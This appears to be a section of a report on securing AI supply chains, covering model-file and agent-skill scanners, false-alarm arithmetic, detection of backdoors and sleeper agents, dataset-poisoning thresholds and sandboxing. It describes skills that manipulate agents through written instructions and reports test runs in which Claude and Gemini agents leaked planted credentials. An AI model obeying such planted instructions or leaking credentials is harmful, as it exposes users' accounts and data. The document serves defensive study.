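| Scanner | Share of all test files it could scan | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 files. The 706 included all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe in the popular repositories, and Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as harmless. This supports the earlier caution about counts of flagged models.

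Their own scanner, DITTO, imitates the steps of loading a file without carrying out the dangerous ones. It records what the file would import, call or change, then analyses how the file uses each function. In three runs on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones.

DITTO missed none of the 92 attacks, which is a strong result, but even if they had been a random sample, its true miss rate could be up to about 3%. The researchers chose the attacks to represent known kinds and one that they had discovered themselves, so DITTO could perform worse against an unfamiliar attack.

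### Scanners for agent skills

Skills are harder to scan than pickle files because the danger may be in the code, in the prose or in how the two work together. *MalSkillBench* tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills by adding known kinds of attack to real skills, and kept only those that behaved maliciously in an isolated environment. Most of the rest came from public registries.

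The best tool designed for skills had an F1 of 88.6%. The strongest detector found 98.4% of the skills with malicious code but did much worse on those that manipulated the agent through written instructions. Tools borrowed from other fields did not solve this problem. They included package scanners, which are designed for code, and detectors of manipulative prompts, which are designed for prose. One borrowed tool's high detection rate was meaningless because it also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

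Detection rates also depend on which skills are tested. For VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, the share of malicious skills detected changed by 66.3 percentage points when the researchers counted only skills from real attacks. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills from real attacks, and most followed one pattern. A tool can therefore score very well on real attacks by recognising a single campaign. The generated skills cover many kinds of attack but may not resemble what attackers will write.

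In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner that scores each skill on suspicious patterns, unusual data, the movement of sensitive information and mismatches between its stated purpose and its code. On 266 malicious and 2,000 harmless skills, it detected 62.4% of the malicious ones, and 63.4% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 96 harmless skills, or 4.8% of them. When the same data were divided differently, the detection rate was similar but the false alarm rate was only about 1%.

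Detection varied with the type of attack. The scanner found 93% of the skills that stole data, 5 of the 12 that relied on manipulative instructions and none of the 11 that destroyed files. Many ordinary tasks involve deleting files, so a tool that flagged every deletion would be unusable.

The researchers also scanned 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. They inspected the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools. They call 1.75% a lower bound on risky content because the scan excluded scripts, where they expect most malicious code to be. Liu and colleagues' study of real malicious skills is evidence against that expectation, since most of the harmful techniques they found were in SKILL.md, which this scan covered.

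### How many alerts are correct

Test collections usually contain a far higher proportion of malicious components than a real registry does. *MalSkillBench* is about half malicious, while Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380. This proportion largely determines what share of a scanner's alerts will be correct.

Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags. The share of alerts that are correct is:

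correct alerts = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a scanner detects 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Both rates are assumptions, and the example treats the 157 confirmed malicious skills as the only ones. The scanner would correctly flag about 149 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 982 of the other 98,223, so about 13% of its 1,131 alerts would be correct.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
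|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 149 | 982 | 13% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 149 | 98 | 60% |
| 100% | 1% | 157 | 982 | 14% |
| 62.4% (SkillsMetric) | 4.8% | 98 | 4,715 | 2% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the share of correct alerts from 13% to 60%, whereas detecting every malicious skill barely raises it. At the original rates, a registry that automatically removed every flagged skill would remove more than six harmless skills for each malicious one.

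The same problem affects model scanners. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* confirmed 23 malicious models among 77,974. If the same number of pickle files also included 23 malicious ones, a scanner with DITTO's rates would flag all 23 and about 546 harmless files, so only 4% of its alerts would be correct. PickleScan would do much worse, raising almost 20,000 false alarms at its rate in the test.

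A second check on flagged components can greatly reduce false alerts. If two scanners each had the assumed rates and made unrelated errors, requiring both to flag a skill would leave about 142 correct alerts and 10 false ones. Their errors are probably related, though, because a legitimate security-testing tool may look dangerous to both. A different kind of second check, such as running the flagged skills in isolation, is more promising. Even after doing this, Liu and colleagues could confirm only about one in five of the remaining skills as malicious.

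A scanner can still be useful when only a low share of its alerts are correct, because reviewing 1,131 skills is far easier than reviewing 98,380. But each alert should be reviewed before anyone acts on it.

### Backdoor detection in weights

Scanners for code cannot find learned backdoors, and testing a model with ordinary requests is unlikely to reveal one either. If the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a test of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including it:

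1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

Some researchers therefore try to recover the trigger from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a team at Microsoft, uses the fact that models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The method prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change its internal signals and its answers in ways typical of a trigger. It needs access to the weights, and it works best when the backdoor always produces much the same output. A backdoor that makes an agent write subtly unsafe code would be harder to recognise.

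Other defences monitor the model while it runs. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of models they had deliberately backdoored. The classifiers predicted with an AUROC above 99% when a model was about to misbehave. Given a random case of misbehaviour and a random normal case, a classifier would score the misbehaviour higher more than 99% of the time. The share of alerts that are correct could still be lower in real use, because triggers may be extremely rare.

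This kind of monitoring can warn a user when a trigger appears, but it cannot certify a downloaded model in advance. The Anthropic researchers also knew their models had backdoors because they had inserted them. A backdoor that an attacker creates by another method might leave different signals.

Comparing a model's scores with those of a clean version takes less work but may reveal nothing, as happened in some of the fine-tuning experiments. A clean result from any of these methods means only that one search found nothing, which is much weaker evidence than a matching hash.

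### Hashing and filtering datasets

After Carlini and colleagues' warning, six datasets added file hashes, but these detect only changes made after the hashes were computed. LAION's hash matching finds only images that are already known.

Filters instead select text by its content. In Graf and colleagues' test, the filters used for the Dolma 3 dataset let through 5.5% of the planted comments that reached them. An attacker who needed 250 comments in the finished dataset would therefore need about 4,500 to reach the filters. The filters select for quality and were not designed to find poison, so well-written poisoned text might pass more often.

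Because a backdoor needs few poisoned documents, a filter may need to remove a large share of them to prevent it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. If an attacker placed 1,000 such documents in the raw data, a filter that removed half would leave 500, still more than enough. The filter would have to remove at least 90% to leave no more than 100.

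False alarms matter less here than in a skill registry, because nobody has to investigate each rejected document and a developer with billions of documents can usually spare some harmless ones. The loss would be more serious for a small dataset of expert answers or records of rare events.

A filter that judges each example separately would also miss both traits passed on through subliminal learning and the strengthening effect of clean data that Clarke and colleagues found. A developer would have to test a model trained on the combined data to look for either.

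### Sandboxes and limited permissions

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. Unlike a scanner, it does not need to detect an attack, because it applies the same limits whether the attack comes from a malicious package, a poisoned model or an instruction in a skill.

Many malicious packages, including the one in the axios attack, run a script during installation, so restricting these scripts can block a common form of attack. GitHub recommends switching them off in build pipelines where possible, and Sonatype reports that npm is changing so that scripts from inherited packages run only with the user's permission. Neither measure would stop malicious code that runs when the program starts.

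Another useful restriction, recommended by insanitybit, is to prevent code that can read credentials from contacting outside servers. LiteLLM's pipeline had no such restriction before the March attack.

In a limited test with agents, Chen, Ji and colleagues ran malicious skills in a container with fake credentials, one of which included a marker that would show if the agent leaked it. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the marker in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models received different sets of skills and both have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results are a poor basis for comparing current models. They do show that an agent's own judgement is not enough, because in many of the runs where Claude noticed a threat, it still carried out part of the task. The leaks did no harm only because the credentials in the container were fake.

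Another 30 of the Gemini runs failed because the container had no network access. The same restriction would also break a legitimate skill that needs an outside service, and users may respond by granting the skill more access than it requires. None of these studies measured how much harm a given limit prevents in ordinary use, or how often it blocks legitimate work.

The furniture shop's agent needs to read one customer's order at a time, contact the courier's server and issue small refunds. The shop could block all other network connections, keep its publishing and payment credentials off the agent's machine and require a person to approve any refund above €50. If a backdoor then made the agent try to download a program from an unknown address, the download would fail. An attacker could still make the agent issue many refunds of €49, so the shop would also need a daily limit on refunds.
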